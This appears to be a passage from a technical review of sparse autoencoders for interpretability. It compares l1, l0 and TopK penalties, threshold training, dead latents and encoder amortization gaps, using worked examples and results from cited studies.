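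The hierarchical example breaks the assumption about variety because feature 2 always occurs with feature 1, so no two inputs have only feature 2 in common. An atom and its opposite can break the assumption about lengths because equal amounts of the two cancel, which is one argument for allowing signed codes. The theorem only compares SAEs with the same k and the same number of latents, so it can't be used to decide whether six colours and shapes or nine combinations is the right description. Nelson and colleagues prove separately that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee the same active latents. For some dictionaries, given any continuous k-sparse encoder, there is another encoder with the same accuracy and different active latents.

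For l1 with a learned dictionary, Dorrell studies data in which each feature occurs alone on some input and some input contains no features. If the atoms are orthogonal, the generating features pass Dorrell's optimality test whenever, for every latent k,

Σ (mean of zⱼ)/(value of zⱼ when alone) ≤ 1, summed over j ≠ k

If a latent always has the same value when it is active, its ratio is the fraction of inputs on which it is active. The sum is then the average number of other active latents, so this condition only covers data with about one active feature per input. Features that violate the condition may still pass the test, which is necessary but not sufficient for a local minimum.

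*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves a recovery result for the SAE loss itself, also for inputs that nearly always contain at most one feature. The result assumes that there are at least as many latents as features and that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. Dorrell points out that at most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy the second condition, and many SAEs have far more than 2d latents.

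Among these results for learned dictionaries, the only necessary and sufficient condition is for a different penalty. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, study a semi-nonnegative factorization that minimizes the squared size of the codes and of the encoder and decoder weights. The encoder is linear plus a bias, with no activation function, and the reconstruction must be exact. There must be fewer features than dimensions, and the feature directions must be linearly independent. The solution then separates the features if and only if their joint values are spread widely enough, meaning that the convex hull of these values contains a certain ellipsoid and the boundaries of the hull and ellipsoid meet only along the coordinate axes. The ellipsoid depends on the covariance of the features and the angles between their directions. The theorem doesn't apply directly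 to SAEs, which have more latents than dimensions and use l1 or l0 penalties. But it shows that even in a much easier setting, uniqueness depends on which combinations of feature values occur in the data.

The following differences matter when choosing between the penalties. "Least-squares values" means the values of the active latents that minimize the squared error.

| | l1 | l0 | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
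| Best exact fit | smallest total of latents | fewest active latents | any with at most k per input |
| Unlimited atoms | one per ray | one per ray | one per ray at k = 1, otherwise undecided |
| (1, 1, 1): axes or pair at 60° | axes | pair | pair at k = 2, undecided at k = 3 |
| Data e₁ and e₁ + e₂ | merged atom | merged atom | merged atom at k = 1, undecided at k = 2 |
| Same hierarchy, independently varying sizes | atom at the edge of the wedge | undecided | undecided at k = 2 |
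| Values of active latents | below least-squares values | least-squares values | least-squares values |
| Feature of size 0.3, orthogonal atoms | dropped if λ > 0.3 | dropped if √(2λ) > 0.3 | dropped if k larger features are present |
| Active latents per input | varies | varies | at most k |
| Exact code unique for a fixed dictionary | if a suitable y exists and active atoms are independent | if it has at most m active latents and the spark exceeds 2m | if the spark exceeds 2k |

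## Matching the penalty in the training loss to the activation

The penalty that an SAE's activation function implies can differ from the one in its training loss. A ReLU SAE usually trains with an l1 penalty, although plain ReLU implies no penalty beyond nonnegativity. A TopK SAE usually trains on squared error alone.

### Which penalty decides

The simplest case has orthonormal atoms (length 1 and at right angles to each other) and an encoder that uses the atoms as its weights. Only the encoder's biases and thresholds are then left to learn. Let c = Dᵀ(x − b) be the correlations between the atoms and the centred input. The loss for one input becomes

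½‖x − b − Dz‖² + λR(z) = ½‖z − c‖² + λR(z) + a term without z

The right-hand side is the problem that defines the proximal operator of R, the penalty in the loss. This operator therefore gives the best output for every input, whatever activation function the encoder has. If some setting of the biases and thresholds produces those outputs, no other setting has a lower average loss, and training pushes the encoder towards it. The activation function matters only where no such setting exists.

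For a ReLU SAE with an l1 loss, the best output is max(c − λ, 0) and the encoder produces max(c + β, 0), so the learned bias is β = −λ. On every input where the latent is active, the derivative of the loss with respect to β is β + λ, so gradient descent moves the bias to −λ from either side. Inputs where the latent is inactive contribute no gradient, so a latent that is never active keeps its current bias.

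For a JumpReLU SAE with an l0 loss, the best output is c above √(2λ) and zero below it. The encoder produces c + β above its threshold, so it should learn β = 0 and θ = √(2λ).

If the same JumpReLU SAE is trained with an l1 loss, the best output is again max(c − λ, 0), which has no jump. The encoder can produce it with β = −λ and a threshold of zero. With that bias, a positive threshold θ would remove small outputs that are optimal under the l1 loss, and removing an output of size θ raises the loss by ½θ². Training therefore lowers the threshold, though the benefit of lowering it further diminishes as θ shrinks. The result is a shifted ReLU, so changing the activation function without changing the loss doesn't remove shrinkage.

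Training can't adjust k, so TopK always allows at most k active latents. Adding an l1 penalty to the loss changes the best code to the k largest correlations, each reduced by λ and set to zero if the result is negative. An encoder with a bias can learn this reduction with β = −λ. An encoder without a bias can't reduce the correlations if its weights must equal the atoms, but if the weights are free, it can shrink a latent by shortening them. For example, with λ = 0.5 and a correlation that is always 2 when the latent is active, weights three quarters as long as the atom give the best value, 1.5.

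The table uses the correlations c = (2.0, 1.2, 0.5, −0.8), with an l1 weight of 0.7 or an l0 weight of 0.245.

| Activation function | Penalty in the loss | Learned parameters | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | l1 | β = −0.7 | (1.3, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU | l0 | β = 0, θ = 0.7 | (2.0, 1.2, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU | l1 | β = −0.7, θ near 0 | (1.3, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| TopK with bias, k = 3 | none | β = 0 | (2.0, 1.2, 0.5, 0) |
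| TopK with bias, k = 3 | l1 | β = −0.7 | (1.3, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| TopK without bias, k = 3 | l1 | none | (2.0, 1.2, 0.5, 0) |

### Why ReLU SAEs reconstruct worse

Zhu and colleagues write the SAE's training objective with the same penalty λR in both the loss and the encoder. They consider only the encoder's λ when they attribute ReLU's weaker results to its l1 weight going to zero.

The λ inside a ReLU makes no difference once the encoder has a bias. If the activation function has a built-in downward shift s and the loss has an l1 weight λ, the encoder produces max(c + β − s, 0), and training sets β = s − λ. With λ = 0.5, the learned bias is −0.3 if s = 0.2 and −0.5 if s = 0, and the outputs are identical. A ReLU SAE would lack a sparsity penalty only if the λ in its loss were also zero, and the ReLU baseline of Gao and colleagues has an l1 penalty there. Zhu and colleagues do note that the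 two λs may be set separately in practice.

The comparisons to be explained also hold sparsity fixed. Gao and colleagues compared ReLU and TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents. A ReLU SAE can reach any such number if λ is large enough, but not without shrinking the latents that stay active. In the orthonormal case, with a cutoff of 0.7, shrinkage adds 0.245 to half the squared error for each active latent under l1, and nothing under l0.

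Gao and colleagues also measured shrinkage in trained SAEs. They kept the same latents active, froze the decoder and searched for the nonnegative values that gave the best reconstruction. These values tended to be higher than the original ones in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. Using them closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two kinds of SAE, so the rest presumably comes from the choice of active latents or from the dictionaries.

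### Training a threshold that has no gradient

The prediction for JumpReLU assumes that training can move the threshold θ, which ordinary gradients can't do. For a single input, a small enough change in θ affects neither the output nor the l0 count unless the pre-activation equals θ.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed in *Jumping Ahead* that the average loss over the data does change smoothly, because raising θ switches the latent off on a few more inputs. Their loss has no factor of ½, and its derivative with respect to θ can be written as

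(2θr̄ − θ² − λ) · p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, and r̄ is the average correlation, over inputs at the threshold, between the latent's atom and the error left when the latent is removed from the reconstruction. Switching off a latent of value θ adds 2θr̄ − θ² to the squared error and lowers the penalty by λ, so the threshold settles where 2θr̄ − θ² = λ. In the orthonormal case without a bias, r̄ = θ, which gives θ = √λ, the same prediction as before for a loss without the ½.

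To estimate this derivative, they use a straight-through estimator, which leaves the network's output unchanged but substitutes an artificial derivative during training. Every input whose pre-activation lies within ε/2 of the threshold contributes to the gradient, where ε is the bandwidth. If ε is too small, few inputs contribute and the estimate is noisy. If it is too large, the estimate is biased.

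The orthonormal case shows one way the bias arises. An input just above the threshold is already reconstructed along the atom, so it contributes −λ, while one just below contributes 2θ² − λ. If the window contains equal numbers of each, the contributions average to θ² − λ, the correct value. But if 60% of the inputs in the window lie just below the threshold, the average is zero at θ = √(λ/1.2), about 9% below the correct threshold of √λ.

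Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a bandwidth of ε = 0.001 and a starting threshold of 0.001, on activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1. These values depend on the data, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic activations, uses 1.0 for both. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses JumpReLU, an l0 penalty and a bandwidth for its SAEs on Qwen3 models.

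In the original recipe, the l0 penalty trains only the thresholds, and only reconstruction error trains the other parameters. This is enough to bring the bias to zero in the orthonormal case, because any nonzero bias adds error to the active latents.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried a loss that penalizes deviations from a chosen number T of active latents. The penalty is λ(L0/T − 1)², where L0 is the number active on the input. The effect of activating one more latent depends on how many are already active. With T = 64 and λ = 1, one more latent raises the penalty by about 0.003 on an input with 70 active latents and lowers it by about 0.007 on an input with 50. No fixed l0 weight corresponds to this loss, and λ alone doesn't predict the thresholds.

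Such a loss also does not guarantee the target number of active latents. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs with this loss while adding noise before the threshold. At the two noisiest settings, the SAEs averaged 122 and 203 active latents instead of 256, because noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds.

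### Replacing l0 with a tanh penalty

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team, describe another way to train JumpReLU SAEs. For atoms of length 1, the sparsity penalty is

λ Σ tanh(4zᵢ)

This function rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. Its slope is 4 at zero, 0.28 at z = 0.5 and 0.005 at z = 1. The penalty therefore pushes small active latents strongly towards zero, as an l1 penalty does, but barely pushes large ones. Unlike the l0 count, it has a useful gradient with respect to the latent's value, and Anthropic lets that gradient reach all the parameters instead of only the thresholds.

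The notes suggest λ of about 10 to 20, for a squared error without the factor of ½. In the orthonormal case, the predicted threshold at λ = 10 is √10, or about 3.2. The tanh is very close to 1 at activations that large, so the penalty acts like l0 and the predicted bias is nearly zero.

Other parts of Anthropic's recipe can move the thresholds away from this prediction. Anthropic uses a bandwidth of 2 and scales activations to an average length of √n, where n is their number of entries. For n = 2,500, the average length is 50, and the bandwidth used by Rajamanoharan and colleagues would be about 0.05 on this scale, 40 times narrower. Anthropic's thresholds start at about 1.1, so the window initially runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. The wider window lets many more inputs contribute to the gradient, but some of them are far from the threshold.

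The loss also contains a small term, the "pre-act loss", which charges an inactive latent for the distance to its threshold. Anthropic found it very helpful in reducing the number of dead latents, meaning latents that are never active. Its weight is only 0.000003, but it applies on every input where the latent is off. In the orthonormal case with λ = 10, a latent that is nearly always off balances the two terms at approximately

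θ² = 10 − 0.000003/p(θ)

The threshold falls only from 3.16 to 3.11 if p(θ) is 0.00001, but to 2.65 if p(θ) is 0.000001. The term mainly lowers the thresholds of latents that rarely come close to being active.

Anthropic raises λ from zero to its final value over the whole of training, so the thresholds have to keep adjusting to a changing penalty. *Sparse but Wrong* used Anthropic's recipe but finished raising λ after 100 million tokens, to keep the penalty constant for most of training.

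### Extra terms in the loss of a TopK SAE

A TopK SAE doesn't need a penalty in its loss, but dead latents are a problem. A latent outside the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so one that never ranks high enough can't improve. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analyses the case where the mean activation is large compared with the variation around it. The mean then shifts each latent's pre-activation up or down by a nearly constant amount, so the same latents keep ranking in the top k.

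Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures. They added an auxiliary loss that trains the highest-ranking dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. This loss, together with initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. The auxiliary loss isn't a sparsity penalty. It disappears once no dead latents are left, and it changes only the dead latents if training treats the error as a fixed target.

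Adding an l1 penalty to a TopK SAE changes which solutions have the lowest loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies language models in which a few huge activation values put most of the variance along a single direction. One atom along that direction can reconstruct this part of the activation. Two atoms at 60° to it can do the same if their components perpendicular to it cancel, but their latents sum to twice the single atom's latent. TopK with k = 64 doesn't distinguish between these solutions, while an l1 penalty is lower for the single atom.

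One test on GPT-2 compared runs that differed only in their random initialization, using the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. The share of these latents with a close match in another run was 6.4% without the l1 penalty and 94.9% with it. The average number of active latents fell only from 64 to 63.47, and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction stayed within 1%. The explanation in terms of a single atom is incomplete, though, because partly aligned atoms still made up 73% of the top 50, compared with 93.6% without the penalty, and their total number rose from 65 to 1,307 per run. So the penalty made the arrangement of these atoms more reproducible without eliminating them.

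Delisle and Tan also compared other training objectives by the same measure, the share of matched latents. On GPT-2, the share was 5.5% for TopK, 11.5% for JumpReLU with thresholds set by a schedule, and 100% for ReLU with an l1 loss. On Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, the shares were 90%, 75% and 95%, respectively. The choice of penalty can thus change the trained dictionary a great deal, at least when several solutions fit the data almost equally well.

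Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, add penalties to TopK SAEs before the selection step, where they can also affect latents that TopK then discards. One version is an l1 penalty on the positive pre-activations that TopK doesn't select. They apply it only to latents that TopK selects somewhere in the batch. The other latents get no reconstruction gradient to counteract the penalty, so it would kill them.

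This penalty doesn't apply to selected values, but it can still shrink them, because a latent has the same bias whether or not TopK selects it. Suppose TopK selects a latent on 1% of inputs, and the latent is positive but unselected on another 20%. With orthonormal atoms, fixed encoder weights and a penalty weight of 0.01, the bias settles near −0.1, which lowers the selected values. An encoder with trainable weights may avoid this shrinkage.

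Their other penalty is the l1 norm of the pre-activations divided by their l2 norm. Doubling all the values leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't shrink them all together. For the positive values (2.0, 1.2, 0.5), it lowers the two smaller ones and raises 2.0.

On image embeddings from three vision models, both penalties generally made the images that activate a latent more alike, with similar or better reconstruction. In one of the larger improvements, the off-support penalty raised the similarity score from 0.346 to 0.474 for a supervised vision transformer on ImageNet with k = 32. Jacquier and colleagues chose penalty weights that kept reconstruction comparable to the baseline, so the results don't show that stronger penalties would preserve it.

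### Swapping the activation function after training

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with one activation function and tested them with another. For ReLU SAEs, switching to TopK or to JumpReLU gave nearly the same reconstruction error at the same average sparsity. Sometimes training with a weak l1 penalty and cutting the smaller latents afterwards worked better than training with a stronger penalty.

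The orthonormal case shows why. For the correlations (2.0, 1.2, 0.5, −0.8), training with an l1 weight of 0.7 gives (1.3, 0.5, 0, 0). Training with a weight of 0.1 and then keeping the top two gives (1.9, 1.1, 0, 0). Both codes have two active latents, but half the squared error is 0.935 for the first and 0.455 for the second. The second error is lower because the weaker penalty shrinks the two active latents by only 0.1 instead of 0.7, and keeping the top two doesn't shrink them further.

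TopK SAEs were less flexible. Raising k after training helped slightly at first, then made reconstruction substantially worse. One source of the damage is overlap between atoms. With orthonormal atoms, keeping another positive latent could only help. In the toy dictionary, the activation (3, 0) has pre-activations (3, 0, 1.8). With k = 1 the reconstruction is exact, so training at that k doesn't penalize the 1.8. With k = 2, the decoder also adds 1.8d₃, which is pure error.

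A fixed threshold in place of TopK worked equally well as long as the average number of active latents stayed below the k used in training. When the average was higher, the threshold did worse than TopK at equal sparsity. Gao and colleagues closed most of this gap by training on two values of k with the loss L(k) + L(4k)/8, which made reconstruction at k slightly worse. Jacquier and colleagues report that their ratio penalty also makes reconstruction less sensitive to the k used after training.

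For BatchTopK, switching to a fixed threshold after training is now routine, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same.

### Comparing learned parameters with the loss

Anyone with a trained SAE, its loss and some activations can check whether the SAE's parameters match the values expected from the loss. The check uses atoms rescaled to length 1 and the value of λ from the end of training. For losses without the factor of ½ on the squared error, the simple predictions are β = −λ/2 for ReLU with l1, and θ = √λ with β = 0 for JumpReLU with l0.

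Those predictions assume orthonormal atoms, but real atoms overlap. A better test starts from the derivative of the average loss with respect to each trained bias or threshold, which should be zero. The table gives the resulting values for atom d of one latent. The first two rows require an encoder bias and assume that the l0 penalty doesn't train it, as in *Jumping Ahead*.

| Average to measure | Penalty in the loss | Expected value |
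|---|---|---|
| dᵀ(x − x̂), over inputs where the latent is active | l1 with weight λ | λ/2 |
| dᵀ(x − x̂), over inputs where the latent is active | l0 or none | 0 |
| dᵀ(x − x̂) with the latent switched off, over inputs near its threshold | l0 with weight λ | θ/2 + λ/(2θ) |

Suppose λ = 0.25 and a latent has learned θ = 0.7, although the simple prediction is 0.5. The last row gives an expected value of 0.53. If the measured average is close to 0.53, the threshold is about where the loss is lowest. The pre-activation of 0.7 then overstates how useful the latent is, perhaps because its atom overlaps with others or because its bias is positive. If the average is 0.7, switching the latent off adds 0.49 to the error and removes only 0.25 from the penalty, so a lower threshold would reduce the loss. Either training hasn't moved the threshold far enough, or the loss contained another term.

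One possible reason is that there is a gap in the pre-activations around the threshold. The threshold then gets no gradient, and moving it within that gap doesn't change the codes. Such gaps may also explain why a wide range of λ gave almost the same number of active latents in the toy experiments of *Sparse but Wrong*.

Thresholds can also be misleading when considered without the encoder biases. In SAEs that *Sparse but Wrong* trained on Gemma-2-2b with Anthropic's recipe, the thresholds rose with the number of active latents, although a weaker penalty should lower them. The encoder biases rose too. A latent is active when its correlation exceeds θ − β, the threshold minus the bias, so this effective cutoff can fall while θ rises if β rises more. The paper suggests that the thresholds may be partly offsetting the biases.

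The stored bias can also understate how far an encoder lowers its pre-activations. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, describes encoders that created part of their negative bias through their weights. Some entries of the input were almost always near zero, so subtracting the centring bias gave them a nearly constant value. By giving these entries weights of the opposite sign, the encoder lowered its pre-activations on almost every input. The averages in the table still apply because they use the SAE's actual errors.

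A mismatch can also be a sign of unstable training. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traced a collapse in reconstruction on one layer of SmolLM3-3B to the effect of threshold learning on dead latents. Resetting the thresholds of dead latents whenever those latents were reinitialized suppressed the collapse.

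## Checking whether the encoder solves the penalized problem

The activation function solves its small problem exactly for any pre-activation, but that problem omits part of the reconstruction error. To see which part, take atoms of length 1, let c = Dᵀ(x − b) be their correlations with the centred input, and expand the square:

½‖x − b − Dz‖² = ½‖z − c‖² + Σ zᵢzⱼ dᵢᵀdⱼ + a term without z, summed over pairs i < j

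An encoder that uses the atoms as its weights minimizes the first term plus the penalty and omits the sum over pairs. That sum is zero for orthonormal atoms, so a single step gives the exact sparse code under all three penalties. When active atoms overlap, the encoder counts the part they share more than once.

### Two overlapping atoms

Suppose the dictionary has only the atoms d₁ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), whose inner product is 0.6. Let b = 0 and x = d₁. The atoms' correlations with x are then (1, 0.6).

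| Activation function | One step | Best code | Objective after one step | Lowest objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.2 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, 0) | 0.292 | 0.18 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0) | 0.43 | 0.125 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.7 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0) | 0.18 | 0 |

We can check that (0.8, 0) solves the l1 problem from its residual, 0.2d₁. The residual's correlation with d₁ is 0.2, which equals λ. Its correlation with d₃ is 0.12, which is less than λ, so turning on the second latent would increase the penalty more than it reduced the reconstruction error.

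JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.7 gives the right result because the false response of 0.6 falls below the threshold. This depends on the size of the input, since for x = 2d₁ the false response is 1.2 and JumpReLU keeps it. TopK with k = 2 has no threshold, so it keeps any positive response that is among the two largest.

### What learned weights can repair

The encoder doesn't have to use the atoms as its weights. With w₁ = (1, −0.75) and w₂ = (0, 1.25), each latent responds with 1 to its own atom and with 0 to the other. TopK with k = 2 then gives the exact codes, (1, 0) for x = d₁ and (1, 1) for x = d₁ + d₃.

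The repair is incomplete for ReLU. A bias of −0.2 on both latents gives the best l1 code for d₁, which is (0.8, 0). With the same bias, the encoder outputs (0.8, 0.8) for d₁ + d₃, but the best code is (0.875, 0.875) because overlapping atoms share the shrinkage. No single bias gives the best code for both inputs. *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* argues more generally that sharing one encoder across all inputs works against the best code for each.

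Adding the third toy atom, d₂ = (0, 1), causes a more serious problem. Since d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, any weights without a bias that give a positive output for d₃ also give one for d₁ or d₂. A bias can remove this false output, but then the output for d₃ is correct at only one size. For example, the weights 5d₃ with a bias of −4 correctly give 1 for d₃ and 0 for d₁ and d₂, but they give 6 instead of 2 for 2d₃.

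### Steps of size 1

The guarantee that a single step improves on the zero code covers only step sizes up to 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix DᵀD. For n unit atoms in d dimensions, L is at least n/d, so a step of size 1 has no guarantee whenever there are more latents than dimensions (n > d).

The failure can be large. Suppose a dictionary has 16 atoms per dimension, spread evenly over all directions, and includes the opposite of every atom. A plain ReLU step of size 1 then reconstructs x as 8x, which has 49 times the squared error of the zero code.

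Sparsity makes such failures less likely, since only the active atoms contribute to the sum over pairs, but small overlaps can still add up. If 32 latents are active at the same value a, and their atoms have pairwise inner products of 0.035, each correlation is a + 31 × 0.035a, or about 2.1a, so the encoder would output about twice the correct values. Scaling down the encoder weights could correct this on average, but not for every input, because the amount of overlap varies.

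A smaller step restores the guarantee but must be repeated to reach the solution, and a single-layer encoder has only one step. In the two-atom example, L is 1.6, so the largest step with the guarantee is 0.625. With that step size and λ = 0.2, the second latent's value over successive steps is 0.25, 0.16, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.

### The amortization gap

The amortization gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best code for the same dictionary and penalty. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that this gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough to produce the best codes and training finds weights that do so.

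*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a standard encoder isn't expressive enough to recover the true codes that generated the data. The proof compares the encoder's output with those codes, not with the minimum of a penalized objective. The theorem assumes that there are more latents than dimensions and that any combination of up to m latents can be active, with m at least 2. It also assumes that the dictionary approximately preserves the lengths of sparse codes and that x has enough dimensions for other algorithms to recover those codes.

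The proof compares ranks. Let A = WᵀD, so that Aᵢⱼ is the response of latent i to atom j. When latents i and j are active at values p and q, the encoder's output for latent i is

pAᵢᵢ + qAᵢⱼ + βᵢ

This equals p over a whole range of values only if Aᵢᵢ = 1, Aᵢⱼ = 0 and βᵢ = 0. Since every pair of latents can occur, A has to be the identity matrix, whose rank is the number of latents. But the rank of A can't exceed the number of dimensions of x, which is smaller. O'Neill and colleagues write the proof for a ReLU without a bias. The version above also covers biases, JumpReLU and TopK, because JumpReLU and TopK, like ReLU, leave active pre-activations unchanged.

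The theorem shows that the encoder can't recover every possible code exactly. It doesn't give the size or frequency of the errors, and it is compatible with older results in which a ReLU encoder recovers most randomly drawn codes after starting close to the true dictionary. If two latents never occur together, the encoder has more freedom in how they respond to each other.

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 latents, 8 dimensions and 3 active latents per input. They scored each method by the average correlation between true and recovered latents after matching. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 latents, 200 dimensions and 20 active latents. When they supplied the true dictionary instead, the highest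 score came from optimizing each code separately, starting from the encoder's output.

The active values came from a normal distribution, so half were negative. A nonnegative encoder that reproduced every positive value exactly and returned zero for the rest would score only about 0.73. The encoder with a hidden layer has the same restriction, so comparing against it tests expressiveness. The comparison with unrestricted sparse coding also reflects the encoder's inability to output negative values.

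On GPT-2 Small, with 16,896 latents, the hidden layer reduced the normalized error from 0.061 to 0.055 and the average number of active latents from 36 to 31, but the share of dead latents rose from 11% to 22%. O'Neill and colleagues also had GPT-4o write an explanation of each of 500 latents, then had a second instance use it to predict where the latent was active. The median score was 0.83 with the hidden layer and about 0.6 without it. Iterative sparse coding also scored about 0.6, though they hadn't optimized it for this scale.

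### Five steps instead of one

An encoder can also repeat its step. Nelson and colleagues do this with a method that Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed in 2010. Starting from z⁽⁰⁾ = 0, each step computes

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(Sz⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − b))

where S and W are learned matrices that all steps share, and W here has one row per latent. Ordinary proximal gradient steps of size μ would have S = I − μDᵀD and W = μDᵀ. In the two-atom example with μ = 1, S has zeros on its diagonal and −0.6 elsewhere, so each active latent lowers the other at the next step. With TopK and k = 2, this brings the second latent from 0.6 to 0. The first latent also drops too far, to 0.64, and the code takes several more steps to settle near (1, 0).

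The study compares four SAEs, each adding one change to the one before:

- TopK, with nonnegative codes
- AbsTopK, which keeps the k entries largest in absolute value, with their signs
- iSAE, which adds a penalty on overlap between atoms
- iSAE-ME, which adds the encoder with five steps

The theorem on agreement between two SAEs requires the dictionary to approximately preserve the lengths of codes, and the overlap penalty comes from this condition. The condition holds if the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix of the atoms active on either of two inputs all lie within δ of 1. Nelson and colleagues measure overlap by the average squared distance of these eigenvalues from 1. For two atoms with inner product 0.6, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so this average is 0.36. During training, they compute this average for the 2k atoms whose pre-activations are largest in absolute value.

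Their impossibility theorem is that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. The proof uses a dictionary with k orthogonal atoms and two extra atoms in the plane spanned by the last two of these. All remaining atoms lie in the span of the k orthogonal atoms. Every reconstruction can use either the last two orthogonal atoms or the two extra ones, with the same error. The dictionary is artificial, since its reconstructions span only k dimensions, and the alternative codes may need negative values. So the theorem doesn't show that training produces such dictionaries.

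The near-identifiability theorem does guarantee that two SAEs nearly agree, but besides limited overlap and varied codes it requires the length of the reconstruction error on almost every input to be at most

ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), with α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

Here ζ measures the variety of the codes. For inputs of length 1, the limit can't exceed roughly 1/(24√k), even when the active atoms are orthogonal. With k = 40, this is a squared error of about 0.00004. None of the trained SAEs in the study has an average error that low, so the theorem doesn't guarantee agreement for them, though it does give a reason to reduce error and overlap. Nelson and colleagues strengthened the variety assumption after acceptance, because formalizing the proof in the computer language Lean showed that the original assumption was too weak.

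They trained each SAE with several random seeds, using 4,096 latents and k = 40. Some data were synthetic, with 768 dimensions and 4,096 true atoms in random directions, and the rest were real activations from the small language model Pythia-160M and from DINOv2. After matching latents between two seeds, they measured agreement as the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in either.

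They also replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which adds one atom at a time and refits all the values after each addition. The table gives average squared errors and agreement between seeds.

| SAE | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: encoder agreement | Synthetic: OMP agreement | Pythia: error | Pythia: encoder agreement | Pythia: OMP agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
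| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

The synthetic codes include both positive and negative values. A nonnegative SAE would need 8,192 latents to represent 4,096 atoms in both directions, so we can't tell from TopK's poor results on the synthetic data how it would do on nonnegative codes.

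The comparison between iSAE and iSAE-ME doesn't have this problem, since both use signed codes. For iSAE, OMP finds largely the same active latents across seeds while the encoder doesn't, so the encoder is the main obstacle to agreement between seeds. Five steps remove this obstacle almost entirely. When the true atoms form clusters and overlap more, five steps still reduce the error from 0.319 to 0.040 and raise agreement from 0.497 to 0.873.

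The five-step encoder reduces the error on both Pythia and DINOv2, but it also reduces agreement. On Pythia, agreement falls from 0.526 to 0.375. On DINOv2, the error falls from 0.237 to 0.191 and agreement from 0.585 to 0.356. The dictionaries also become less similar between seeds. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training, not to the expressiveness of the encoder. Comparison with OMP doesn't test this explanation, because OMP agrees less between seeds than the SAE encoders do and, as a greedy method, may miss the best code. Agreement also doesn't measure closeness to the best code, since two encoders can make the same mistake.

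Downstream tests on Pythia were mixed. Replacing activations with iSAE-ME's reconstructions gave the language model a loss of 3.906, compared with 3.974 for TopK. The two methods detected known concepts with nearly the same accuracy, but iSAE-ME was worse than TopK at removing spurious correlations from a classifier. The extra steps lengthened training by only 10–15%. However, S needs an entry for every pair of latents, 16.8 million here, so the design would be hard to scale to millions of latents.

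### Training with a solver

Using more computation for each code doesn't have to make real dictionaries less stable. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) train without a learned encoder. For every input, they run 30 iterations of FISTA, a version of the proximal gradient method with momentum, on the nonnegative l1 problem. They then refit the active latents without the penalty and update the dictionary. The correlation between matched latents from different seeds averaged 0.78 over four vision and language models, about 36% above the average for six kinds of SAE.

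On Pythia-160M, refitting reduced the number of dead atoms from 9,767 of 12,288 to zero and raised the variance explained by the codes from 69% to 92%, at a similar number of active latents. Solving the l1 problem well is therefore not enough to learn a good dictionary, because the shrunken values also affect the dictionary updates. Even with refitting, 3,191 atoms were near-duplicates of others until Choi and colleagues added a penalty on similar atoms that are active together.

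### Better codes for a poor dictionary

A solver can only find the best code for the dictionary it is given. Choi and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic nonnegative codes with about 60 active latents, then froze the dictionaries and re-solved for the codes. The table shows how closely the learned atoms matched the true ones and how the new codes compared with the encoder's.

| SAE | Similarity of atoms to the true ones | Correlation with true codes, before and after | Share of variance explained, before and after |
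|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3,072 latents | 0.983 | 0.833, 0.975 | 0.659, 0.885 |
| TopK, 3,072 latents | 0.982 | 0.862, 0.947 | 0.812, 0.920 |
| ReLU, 12,288 latents | 0.367 | 0.157, 0.168 | 0.268, 0.249 |
| TopK, 12,288 latents | 0.181 | 0.023, 0.023 | 0.400, 0.423 |

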